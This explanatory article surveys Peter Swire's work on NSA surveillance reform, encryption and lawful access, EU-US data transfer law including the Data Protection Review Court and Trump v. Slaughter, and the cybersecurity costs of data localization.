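# Peter Swire on privacy law, data flows and AI governance

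## Who is Peter Swire, and what does he say about government surveillance?

Peter Swire is an American law professor who has worked on privacy, as a scholar and in government, since the early years of the commercial internet. Under President Clinton he was Chief Counselor for Privacy in the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies. His Georgia Tech profile page, *Peter Swire*, describes him as the first person responsible for privacy policy across the US government. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents in 2013 that revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance, President Obama appointed Swire to a five-member Review Group to recommend changes. The same year Swire moved from Ohio State University to Georgia Tech, where he holds a chair in cybersecurity and privacy.

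Swire is also the lead author of *U.S. Private-Sector Privacy*, a textbook for people training as privacy professionals, now in its fourth edition. He is research director of the Cross-Border Data Forum, which he announced in 2018 with the law professors Théodore Christakis and Jennifer Daskal to study government requests for data held in other countries. He also has a paid role as senior counsel at Alston & Bird, a law firm with a privacy practice. Companies that move data between countries have a stake in many of the questions he writes about, and some have funded his work. Google, Intel and Microsoft, for example, gave financial support for his 2012 article on encryption. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, but they are a reason to examine closely the ones that favor such companies.

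Much of this work uses a few legal terms. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person; in EU law it often includes IP addresses and usernames. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that governs how organizations use personal data and when that data may leave the EU. A cross-border transfer happens when an organization sends personal data to another country or lets someone there read it. Data localization is a legal or practical requirement to keep data inside one country or region.

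### Bulk telephone records

In the most contentious programme that Snowden exposed, the NSA relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect records of most telephone calls in the United States. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and trace its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts.

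The Review Group made 46 recommendations in its December 2013 report. It advised the government to stop holding the database and to have phone companies or a private third party keep the records instead. It said agencies should get a court order for the particular records they needed. The group also concluded that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have obtained the useful information in time with ordinary court orders.

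Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015. In *Non-Academic Publications*, the annotated list on his website, Swire describes a "close fit" between the law and the group's work. The two match well on telephone records but less well on other matters.

| Review Group, 2013 | USA Freedom Act, 2015 |
|---|---|
| End government storage of bulk phone records | Ended bulk collection; the companies keep the records |
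| Require a court order for particular records | Requires one, tied to a specific search term such as a phone number |
| Create a public advocate to argue before the secret surveillance court | Created a panel of outside experts whom the court may call on |
| Publish more about surveillance orders and court opinions | Did so, within limits |
| Require a judge's approval for national security letters (FBI demands for records) | Did not; it barred their use for bulk collection, by requiring a specific search term, and changed the secrecy rules |
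| Require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans | Did not |

A close fit also does not prove influence. On May 7, 2015 a federal appeals court had ruled that the telephone programme exceeded what Congress had authorized, and Section 215 was about to expire, so Congress had to act in any case. Later events support the group's judgement of the programme more than they support Swire's claim about the statute. In 2018 the NSA deleted the call records it had gathered under the new system, because companies had sent some it had no authority to receive. It shut the system down early the next year, and Congress let the power lapse in 2020.

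### Section 702

By contrast, the Review Group judged Section 702 valuable and wanted to keep it. This law lets agencies collect, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners who are abroad. But the group worried about the Americans those foreigners write to. When a foreign target writes to someone in Ohio, the agencies collect both sides of the exchange, and the FBI can later search for the Ohioan's name without the warrant it would need to read that person's email directly. The group recommended requiring a warrant for such searches, with an exception for threats to life. In 2017 Swire and Richard Clarke, another member of the group, returned to the subject in "Reform Section 702 to Maintain Fourth Amendment Principles", an essay whose title refers to the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

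Swire therefore favors keeping Section 702 but changing it. He has often told European audiences that critics underrate the safeguards in US surveillance law, while at home he has pressed for more of them. Congress has not adopted the warrant rule. It came closest in April 2024, when an amendment to impose one failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed the law for two years.

By June 2026 the law was about to expire for the first time. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that a House vote to extend it had failed, and ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributed the failure of a temporary extension to members of both parties. A court authorizes the programme a year at a time, and McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to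 lapse on Friday* that collection may continue after the law expires until the current authorization runs out, with companies still obliged to hand over material. Some lawmakers feared that a company would stop cooperating and go to court, although people on all sides thought it would probably lose. These accounts date from June 12, the day of the deadline, so they don't show how long any gap lasted or whether Congress has since closed it.

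### Encryption: from export controls to the "golden age"

Swire's longest-running argument about surveillance concerns encryption, which makes a message readable only to someone who holds the key. In *Encryption and Globalization*, Swire and Ahmad (2012) use the history of the wiretap to explain why the internet needs encryption. On copper telephone lines, police could listen by touching a second wire to the line outside a house. That method did not work on glass fibre, so in 1994 Congress required phone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. The law left out internet traffic, which poses a different problem. A phone call crosses the equipment of a few known companies, but an email passes through computers whose owners neither party knows, and any of them may copy it.

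The first round of the dispute, in the 1990s, was about exports. The US government restricted foreign sales of products with strong encryption because it feared losing the ability to read foreign targets' communications. Longer keys make encryption much harder to break. A 40-bit key, the limit in Indian law when Swire and Ahmad were writing, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tries a billion a second can test them all in roughly 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the time needed, so the same machine would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to test every value of a 128-bit key.

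The Clinton administration then proposed the Clipper Chip as a compromise. Under its key escrow system, a trusted party would hold a copy of each key and release it to agents with legal authority. Critics doubted that the government would guard the keys well or use them wisely, and the scheme also had technical flaws. Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading. The Conversation (2025) describes how officials learned from PGP, free software that anyone could download, that no law could recall a program once it was online. In 1999 the administration gave way and allowed largely unrestricted exports. Swire chaired the White House working group on encryption in the run-up to that decision, so his history of this first round is the account of a participant whose side won.

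Round two began around 2010, when the FBI warned that it was "going dark" because criminals were moving to services it could not tap. Swire and Ahmad replied that agencies were living in a "golden age of surveillance". Most encryption at the time protected a message only on its way between the user and a company such as Google. The company could still read it, and the police could serve the company with an order. Agencies had also gained sources that hardly existed a generation earlier, including the location of every mobile phone, records of who contacts whom, and large commercial databases about individuals. Swire and Ahmad argued that an agency offered the surveillance powers and technology of either 1990 or 2011 would surely choose those of 2011.

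That is a good answer to the claim that police are worse off overall, but a weaker one to a detective who knows that two suspects exchanged 40 messages on the night of a crime and cannot read any of them. Police may have more data in total and still lack the piece that would prove intent, and the test does not measure how often that happens.

### The third round: end-to-end encryption

End-to-end encryption prevents anyone between the sender and the recipient from reading a message, which removes the company that made round two easy for the police. Swire, Ahmad and the computer scientist Michael Specter discuss it in an article Swire posted in July 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *End-to-End Encryption and "Going Dark"*, they identify five technically distinct scenarios and find a "substantial gap" between the belief that this encryption always blocks lawful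 access and the way communications work in practice. A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists the five as true end-to-end encryption, cloud backup, software as a service, on-device scanning and the "ghost" protocol. Police access in each scenario depends on where a readable copy of the message exists.

With true end-to-end encryption, readable copies of messages exist only on the two devices. A provider that receives an order can hand over account details and whatever records it keeps of contacts and times. WhatsApp keeps a fair amount, while Signal has been able to hand over little more than the dates an account was created and last connected. To get the content, police must seize and unlock a phone, hack it, or persuade someone in the conversation to cooperate.

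Cloud backup often undoes this protection without the user noticing. The message travels encrypted, but the phone then saves a copy with a storage company, and if that company holds the key, investigators can get the conversation with a warrant. Users can prevent this with a setting, which is why governments fight over that setting. *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* (2025), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, recounts how Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its fully encrypted backups, and how Apple responded by withdrawing that option from British users. Hatta (2026) records in *The Geopolitics of Cryptography* that the British government later gave up the demand after American intervention.

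With software as a service, such as an online document editor or an ordinary chatbot, the company has to read the user's data to provide the service. Whether the link can be called "end-to-end" depends on who counts as an end, a point that Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, trace to the cryptographers Chelsea Komlo and Britta Hale. Police can usually get readable content from the company, unless it has designed its system so that it can't read the data, as Meta says it has for some AI chats.

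On-device scanning checks messages or images on the phone before the app encrypts them. Police would receive reports of whatever the software flags, such as a match with known abuse images, rather than the whole conversation. But whoever controls the list of forbidden material can add to it. Under the ghost protocol, the provider secretly adds an officer to a chat as an extra member. The officer can read everything sent after that, but usually not earlier messages. France considered a version of this protocol in 2025.

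The first three scenarios describe services people use now, while the last two mostly describe what governments would like providers to build. The gap that Swire and colleagues point to is therefore real, but it comes mainly from backups, services whose content the company can read, and records about messages. The part that comes from backups shrinks whenever a provider encrypts them by default.

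The article's other main contribution is to show how widely end-to-end encryption is used outside messaging. The authors find it in the protocol that secures websites, in the virtual private networks that link offices, and in "zero trust" security, which checks every connection instead of trusting a company's internal network. US and EU law now require zero trust security. A broad ban would therefore damage banks and government departments along with chat apps. This argument is persuasive against a badly drafted law but weaker against one confined to messaging services. Another reader of Schneier's blog also objected that website connections often end at an intermediate server, which makes them hop-by-hop rather than end-to-end.

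### The least trusted country

Of the arguments Swire and Ahmad made in 2012, the "least trusted country" problem has held up best. In the 1990s, people debated whether Americans could trust their own government with encryption keys. On a global network, many governments can demand the keys, and a message is then only as safe as the least trustworthy of them allows.

Suppose an engineer in Delhi discusses a power station with a colleague over a messaging app, and India requires the app's maker to build in access for its police. The maker also does business in Pakistan, whose government learns of the access and demands to use it as a condition of staying in the market. The maker can no longer answer that access is impossible. A requirement meant to let Indian officials read criminals' messages has given Pakistan a way to read about an Indian power station. The risk also grows as more governments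 gain access. If each government has a 99% chance of keeping its access safe from thieves and misuse in a given year, and their failures are independent, users face a 1% annual risk with one government. The chance that at least one government fails is about 39% with 50 governments and about 87% with 200. The 99% is invented for illustration, but the risk would grow with any figure below 100%.

The argument's weak point is the inference that access for one country leads to access for another. A company can refuse Pakistan while obeying India, and Apple's retreat in Britain shows that a firm can offer different protection in different countries. A company's ability to refuse depends on its size and what it stands to lose. The argument is strongest when the access is a general capability, as with the British order, and weaker when a court orders help with a single account.

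### The case for the police

Police and prosecutors start from the principle, older than the internet, that a judge may authorize the state to read a suspect's letters. *End-to-End Encryption* (2021), a paper from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, compares lawful interception to a visit to the sorting office, where an officer shows a warrant and the manager picks out the suspect's mail. With end-to-end encryption, the manager has nothing to pick out, even if the crime is serious and the warrant is sound. A private company's design decision then determines whether the state can read a suspect's messages, which legislatures and courts used to decide. At the Internet Governance Forum session *WS199 Ensuring the online coexistence of human rights* (2024), one speaker called for "carefully governed and exceptional lawful access" as part of a government's duty to protect people from serious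 harm.

The evidence is most compelling on child exploitation. In 2022 Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, killed himself after blackmailers threatened to share an intimate picture of him. According to Digital Watch's *WS #199 Ensuring the online coexistence of human rights & child safety*, Katie Noyes of the FBI cited the case, saying that the content of the messages explained what had led to his death and helped identify other possible victims. Records of contacts alone would have shown that strangers wrote to DeMay, but not that they drove him to suicide. The police also could not have relied on seizing the offenders' phones at the start, because the offenders were in Nigeria.

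National figures are harder to interpret. Reports of suspected abuse to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, as Meta extended end-to-end encryption on Messenger. Police think the missing reports reflect abuse that is now hidden. But companies had also begun to bundle related reports, and the 2024 total was 29.2 million when incidents were counted separately. The FBI's best-known figure, nearly 7,800 phones it could not unlock in one year, was greatly inflated by a counting error, as the bureau admitted in 2018. The most useful figure for settling the dispute would be the number of investigations that fail for lack of message content even when other data is available, but neither side has produced it.

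Courts have nevertheless begun to give weight to the child-safety argument. Crowell & Moring's *The next saga in the end-to-end encryption debate* (2026) describes an order requiring Meta to keep end-to-end encryption off Instagram for five years.

Security agencies, however, have moved somewhat closer to Swire's position. After hackers whom officials linked to China broke into American telephone companies, senior FBI and cybersecurity officials advised the public to use encrypted messaging. Lawfare held a podcast debate about this change of tone. Lawfare noted in a separate article that Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined the United States in recommending end-to-end encryption, but Britain did not. The officials' advice supports the 2012 claim that encryption is primarily a security tool and only secondarily an obstacle to the police.

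Cryptography research poses a more awkward challenge for Swire. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, points to research on protocols that would give governments exceptional access without weakening security for everyone else. If that research succeeds, an argument based on security becomes much weaker, and defenders of encryption will need to explain why privacy matters even when exceptional access is secure. Part of the least trusted country problem would remain, because even a perfectly secure access system would serve whichever government holds the key.

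### Police requests across borders, and the abuse of power

Swire's support for the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, reflects the same concern with many governments and one network. The Act confirms that American warrants cover data that US providers store abroad. It also lets approved foreign governments send orders directly to US companies in serious criminal cases. Previously, a British detective who wanted a British suspect's Gmail messages had to ask the US Justice Department to obtain an American warrant, which could take most of a year. In essays including "Why the CLOUD Act is Good for Privacy and Human Rights", Swire and Daskal defended the change. They argued that delays were pushing other countries towards data localization and cruder ways of getting data, whereas the Act makes access conditional on human-rights standards and bars foreign governments from using it to target Americans.

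Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the Act removes the American judge. Foreign police can obtain messages and live wiretaps under their own legal standards, and US officials decide which countries qualify, with little court review. The objection has substance, since a judge checked each request under the older procedure, which is partly why it was slow. Swire's case depends on the alternative being data localization or covert access rather than a faster version of that procedure, and on US officials approving only governments that deserve it. The Act does not itself solve the encryption problem, because agreements under it cannot require companies to be able to decrypt data.

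Some of Swire's later work concerns abuse of power by the American government. In *Academic Publication*, Swire lists "Privacy and Democracy", posted in June 2025, whose subtitle names journalists and the political opposition as the people who need protection from such abuse. That September he filed a court brief supporting the independence of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog for counterterrorism surveillance, after President Trump had dismissed its Democratic members. The safeguards that Swire has spent years describing to Europeans depend partly on bodies like that board, so a president who can remove its members can weaken those safeguards without changing surveillance law.

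## Can personal data lawfully flow from Europe to the United States?

European law has restricted exports of personal data since the 1990s, and Swire has studied the effect on American business for almost as long. In 1998 he and Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, published *None of Your Business*, a book about the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The directive, which the GDPR later replaced, barred transfers to countries without "adequate" privacy protection, and the United States had no general privacy law that would obviously qualify. Swire and Litan examined the activities the ban could affect, most of them routine, from personnel files and audits to call centers. For example, a company that kept its Paris staff's records on a server in Ohio was exporting personal data.

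The legal problem has proved as broad as they thought, and Swire returned to the study in November 2020 for lessons about data localization. Data has still kept flowing, because officials have found a new legal basis each time a court struck down the old one. The usual basis is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The first one for the United States, in 2000, covered companies that joined the Safe Harbor scheme and promised to follow its privacy principles.

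### Two agreements struck down

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Facebook in Europe. He argued that after Snowden's disclosures nobody could believe that Facebook kept his data safe from the NSA. The case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which struck down the Safe Harbor decision in October 2015 (Schrems I). The court held that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. American law failed this test because it allowed general access to the content of communications and gave Europeans no way to see or delete what agencies held. The day before the ruling, Swire had published an essay arguing that the court's adviser had misunderstood US intelligence law.

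A second arrangement, the Privacy Shield, followed in 2016 and included an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. Schrems meanwhile pursued Facebook over its use of standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved contract terms that allow data to leave the EU without an adequacy decision. When that dispute came before the Irish High Court, Facebook retained Swire as an expert witness on US surveillance law. He testified that American safeguards were, overall, stronger than those in EU countries. Under Irish rules an expert's duty is to the court, but Facebook chose him and his conclusion helped its case.

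The Court of Justice measured American law against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights rather than against the practices of French and German spies, which lie largely outside EU law. In July 2020 (Schrems II), it annulled the Privacy Shield decision. It found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson answered to the Secretary of State, had no protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The court upheld standard contractual clauses, but a company using them must check whether the receiving country's surveillance law overrides the contract, and stop the transfer if it does.

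Swire had warned in *Le Monde* in 2019 that such a ruling could block data from going to the United States while it still moved freely to China. His complaint was fair given whom Europeans were suing at the time, but it has become less fair since the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers to China.

### Why Europeans cannot simply sue

Within a month of Schrems II, Swire and Kenneth Propp of Georgetown University proposed ways to give Europeans a remedy, and Théodore Christakis later joined them. The obvious remedy was a lawsuit in an American court, but the Constitution lets federal courts hear only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have "standing", meaning a concrete injury of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme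 Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could claim damages for this.

Secret surveillance makes the problem worse because its targets seldom know about it. In 2013 the court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that agencies had intercepted their messages or were certain to do so.

Many advocacy groups urged Congress to create a special tribunal by statute. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) looked for an alternative because, as they recall in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, a statute protecting the tribunal's judges from dismissal would almost certainly have led to litigation over whether Congress may limit the president's power to fire officials.

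### One complaint, from Lyon to Washington

In October 2022, President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which limited electronic surveillance to listed purposes and to what is necessary and proportionate. A Justice Department regulation created the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC), an executive-branch body that rules on complaints from Europeans. Based on these changes, the European Commission adopted a third adequacy decision in July 2023, for companies that certify under the new Data Privacy Framework.

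Suppose a teacher in Lyon suspects that an American agency has read emails she stored with a US company. She can complain in French, for free, to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. She must explain her suspicion, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone collected her data, a requirement that defeats most such lawsuits. The CNIL checks her identity and forwards the complaint, through the secretariat of the EU's data protection authorities, to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the office of the US Director of National Intelligence.

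The officer investigates with access to classified files. If an agency has broken the rules, the officer can order a remedy, such as deleting the data, and the agency must comply. The teacher then receives a fixed reply stating that either the review found no violation or the officer required appropriate remediation. She does not learn which is true, or whether anyone collected her emails.

She has 60 days to ask the DPRC to review the outcome, again through the CNIL. A panel of three judges chooses a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who argues for her interests. The advocate is not her lawyer and cannot tell her what the file contains. The judges decide whether the officer applied the law correctly and had enough evidence. They can order a different remedy, and their decision binds the agencies. The teacher gets much the same fixed reply as before and learns more only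 if the government declassifies the information.

Christakis and colleagues compare the DPRC with the French and German bodies that review secret surveillance. The secrecy has a drawback in any country. Outsiders cannot tell from the DPRC's replies to complainants alone whether the court has ever ruled against an agency.

### A regulation that binds its author

The judges sit within the executive branch, so the design must stop the executive from directing or dismissing them. Under the regulation, the attorney general appoints them from outside government for fixed, renewable terms, does not supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. The attorney general issued these rules and could repeal them, but the authors' central legal claim is that they bind the executive until they are repealed.

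They rely on two Supreme Court cases. In the first, Joseph Accardi was fighting deportation before the Board of Immigration Appeals, which a Justice Department regulation required to use its own judgment. He claimed that before the board ruled, the attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" that included him. The court held in 1954 that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decisions while the regulation remained in force. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), President Nixon argued that a special prosecutor's demand for the White House tapes was a dispute within the executive branch that no court could settle. The court disagreed because the prosecutor had authority to seek the tapes under a regulation that was still in force.

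Watergate also shows that a rule against dismissal can fail to protect an official. In October 1973 the acting attorney general, Robert Bork, fired the first special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, although a regulation allowed dismissal only for "extraordinary improprieties". Bork abolished the regulation three days later. A federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox never returned to the job. A DPRC judge fired without cause should likewise win in court, but the ruling might come too late to matter.

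Christakis and colleagues add that the government could repeal the regulation only through the public, reasoned procedure required to adopt it. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the Justice Department issued the regulation as a final rule without first inviting public comment, and could presumably repeal it the same way, as long as it gave reasons. A stronger deterrent is that the Commission made its adequacy decision depend on the regulation, so a president who repealed it would endanger the transfers that American companies want.

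### The Latombe judgment

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the DPRC was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The General Court, which ranks just below the Court of Justice, rejected the whole case on September 3, 2025, as Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. On independence, it looked at the guarantees surrounding the judges rather than whether a statute or a regulation had created them. On bulk collection, it held that subsequent review by the DPRC was enough.

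The judgment is the best evidence that the design satisfies European law, but it concerns the facts as they stood in 2023, and Latombe has appealed. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported on November 19 that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled. CEPA, a policy institute, notes doubts about whether Latombe has standing to bring the case. The General Court did not decide that question, so the Court of Justice could dismiss the appeal without deciding whether the DPRC is independent.

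### Does Trump v. Slaughter reach the DPRC?

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump and overturned a 1935 precedent. It held that Congress may not shield the commissioners from removal, because they exercise executive power on the president's behalf. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, said that the entire structure of the Data Privacy Framework had "just collapsed".

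Christakis, Propp and Swire replied on July 8 that the DPRC survives. They had helped to develop the design they were defending, so their arguments are worth examining one at a time.

They argue mainly that the ruling restrains Congress, whereas the executive itself set the limits on removing DPRC judges. They compare these limits to a tax regulation that waives a penalty for anyone who pays within 30 days. The tax agency is bound by its own rule and cannot collect the penalty from someone who paid on day 20, yet nobody thinks the rule takes power away from the president. The majority in *Slaughter* also cited *Nixon* with approval. Max Noll is much gloomier about the framework as a whole, but he agrees in Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) that rules the executive imposes on itself do not raise the constitutional problem the court identified.

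The authors also point out that the majority declined to decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. They put the DPRC in this group because it hears complaints and issues binding rulings. If they are right, *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may protect the DPRC's judges, and the court could still rule against the DPRC later.

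Their remaining argument is that DPRC judges are "inferior officers", officials below the top rank whom the law can protect from dismissal under older cases. The judges' appointment by the attorney general and their narrow jurisdiction both support this classification. However, the authors do not discuss *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior in the executive branch could review their rulings. No superior can review a DPRC ruling either, and European law requires this independence.

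noyb's objection is simpler: the DPRC is independent only under an order that Trump can change at any moment, and which does not bind the president anyway. The second half of this is more plausible than it may seem. Justice Department lawyers under President George W. Bush took the view that a president may depart from an executive order without formally changing it, which makes the regulation the sturdier half of the design. The first half is simply true, and the authors accept it, since they claim only that the rules bind while they remain in force. But presidents could revoke orders before *Slaughter* too, and the General Court upheld the DPRC all the same. noyb has given a reason to think *Latombe* was wrong, not a reason to think that *Slaughter* changed anything for the DPRC.

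The authors assume that the General Court decided *Latombe* correctly and ask only whether *Slaughter* alters its premises. They do not address what *Slaughter* means for the FTC's role in the framework, which they call an important and difficult question that needs separate analysis.

### The FTC's lost independence

That question is the more immediate threat to the adequacy decision. One part of the decision concerns access by American intelligence agencies, the issue that decided both Schrems judgments. The other concerns what companies do with the data, and here the European Commission relied mainly on the FTC to enforce companies' promises. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, quote the passage in which the Commission called the FTC independent and cited the limits on removing its commissioners that the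 Supreme Court has now struck down. By noyb's count, the adequacy decision relies on the FTC 259 times.

Noll explains that the EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection, and that in 2010 the Court of Justice applied this even to authorities that supervise only private companies. Under the GDPR, the Commission must also consider whether the other country has an independent supervisor. Noll concludes that independence is a condition of adequacy and that the FTC no longer meets it. He suggests that Trump could use an executive order to restore the independence of at least the part of the FTC that handles European data, much as Biden did for surveillance complaints, but he thinks this is unlikely.

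Officials on both sides deny that anything needs repair. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November 2026 that the FTC can still police companies' promises, and that complaints go through the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration before they reach the FTC. His account shows that enforcement can continue, but not that it is free of political control, as the treaties require. In July, the EU's data protection authorities were worried enough to ask the Commission for a review.

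For now the decision stands, and more than 3,700 organizations use the framework. Dvoretzky and colleagues think the Commission is unlikely to withdraw it, but see at least a "reasonable possibility" that the Court of Justice will annul it. Schrems had not filed his promised case by mid-November, and noyb expects such a case to take two to three years. The Commission must decide in 2027 whether its finding is still justified. Section 702 may also have changed by then. According to CEPA, Congress missed the June 2026 deadline, and the current court approvals expire in March 2027.

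### Would contracts be enough?

Christakis and colleagues argue that losing the adequacy decision over the FTC's lack of independence would do less damage than people fear. Most transfers to the United States already use standard contractual clauses, which have never depended on the FTC's independence. They rely on the contract, on the European regulator of the company sending the data, and on that company's duty to stop sending it if the recipient cannot comply. Biden's safeguards also protect data sent under the clauses, and Europeans could still complain to the DPRC because the attorney general designated them for access separately from the adequacy decision.

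By the same reasoning, transfers under standard contractual clauses also depend on the DPRC. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend Facebook's transfers under these clauses, because the clauses could not make up for the defects in American surveillance law. The 2023 adequacy decision came before the suspension took effect. If the Court of Justice rejected the DPRC in Latombe's appeal, companies using the clauses would face the same problem again.

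noyb says they face it already, because the risk assessments that companies must write for such transfers usually rely on the DPRC and on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, more cautiously advises companies to consider whether the FTC's position affects their assessments. On the DPRC, noyb's point fails if the July article is right about self-imposed limits. The board is a different matter.

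### The oversight board

The board reports to Congress and the public on counterterrorism surveillance. Biden's order also encourages it to review the complaints system each year, which would give Europeans some view of a process whose results they never see. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign or lose their posts, without alleging any wrongdoing. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

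Swire (2025), in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees*, argued that Congress meant the board's members to be independent. An earlier version of the board sat within the White House, and one member resigned after officials there edited a report line by line. Congress responded in 2007 by making the board an independent agency and deleting the provision that members served "at the pleasure of the President". Swire also compared the board to a tribunal, because it judges secret programmes that ordinary courts can rarely examine. He found no official American statement before 2025 that denied the board's independence, and US officials had stressed it to the EU for about a decade.

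A trial judge had already ordered both members reinstated in May 2025. According to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the appeals court suspended that order on July 1, finding that the statute does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members, and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The appeal was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board. A victory would now come too late for Felten, whose term could not run past January 2026, but LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028.

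The distinction that protects the DPRC weakens the board members' position. Noll treats their dismissals as a possible breach of Biden's order, and so as unaffected by *Slaughter*, but the trial judge based the ruling on the 2007 statute. Any protection the members have therefore comes from Congress, which is the kind of protection the Supreme Court ruled against in *Slaughter*. The board may still qualify for the exception the Court preserved for bodies that only investigate and inform in support of Congress's work, since it does little else. But the members must first persuade the appeals court that Congress limited removal at all, because the statute never says so.

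Swire's brief argues that if a president could remove the members at will, the board "obviously" could not set its own agenda. It also notes that the General Court cited the board's independence and its yearly review of the DPRC in ruling against Latombe. If Trump wins the appeal, Schrems will be able to quote Swire's brief against the redress system Swire helped design. The July 2026 article does not discuss the board.

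## Do limits on sending data abroad make a country safer?

The EU restricts data exports mainly to protect individuals' rights. Governments also restrict them for security, and Swire has examined that justification. He and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, a colleague at Georgia Tech, argue that data localization makes an organization's computers easier to attack. He also works with Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Yale, on recent American laws that keep Americans' data away from China and a few other countries.

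Swire's work with Kennedy-Mayo concerns "hard" localization, a ban on sending data abroad. Its conclusions don't apply to milder laws that only require companies to keep a copy of the data in the country.

### How defenders use data from abroad

*Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024) sorts the harms by method of attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that intruders have used. The catalogue groups 196 techniques under 14 tactics, or goals, such as getting into a network, gaining wider access rights and stealing data. Three of the six authors worked for CrowdStrike, a security company that sells the kind of worldwide monitoring the paper defends, and Microsoft helped fund the research.

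Suppose an accountant in Munich opens an email that seems to come from her boss and installs a program that lets an intruder control her computer. The intruder then uses her account to look for more valuable machines. Since the account is genuine, antivirus software may find nothing wrong. The signs are unusual activity, such as a login at three in the morning or logins on two computers at once. If her company runs its security from Atlanta, staff there need her username, device and location, and a record of her normal habits. They need these quickly, because intruders take about an hour and a half on average to move to a second machine, according to CrowdStrike. Under hard localization, the Atlanta team could not look at the Munich records.

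Threat hunters, who search for intruders that have already got past a company's defenses, also depend on data from other organizations. They start from traces of earlier attacks, such as the IP addresses and account names the attackers used. If a gang attacks firms in Brazil and then in Germany, the traces from Brazil help the German firms only if someone can send them there.

Companies also hire testers to attack their systems and report the weak points. A tester who gets into the Munich office can't legally send account details to a server in another country the way a real intruder would, so the company would learn less about its weaknesses than a criminal could.

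In a June 2023 draft of the study, the authors concluded that 13 of the 14 tactics would become harder to defend against without personal data. The exception was "execution", the running of malicious code. But they assumed that the data had been removed altogether. Localization leaves the data with defenders inside the country, so the count overstates the harm.

### The detection model

The draft also estimates how much localization would slow detection. In its example, an attacker has found a flaw that nobody else knows about and is trying it on a list of 100 million internet addresses, one a minute to avoid notice. A security company has sensors at 100,000 of those addresses and discovers the campaign when the attacker first reaches one of them. Localization then splits the sensors into two equal groups that cannot share data.

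With all the sensors in view, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting one. The chance that the attacker hits at least one in *n* attempts is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 80% after roughly 1,610 attempts, or 27 hours. With half the sensors in view, each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance, and reaching 80% takes about 3,220 attempts. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a small country that can see only 1% of the sensors.

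| Sensors in view | Chance per attempt | Average time to detection | Time to an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 16.7 hours | 26.8 hours |
| 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 33.3 hours | 53.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 69 days | 112 days |

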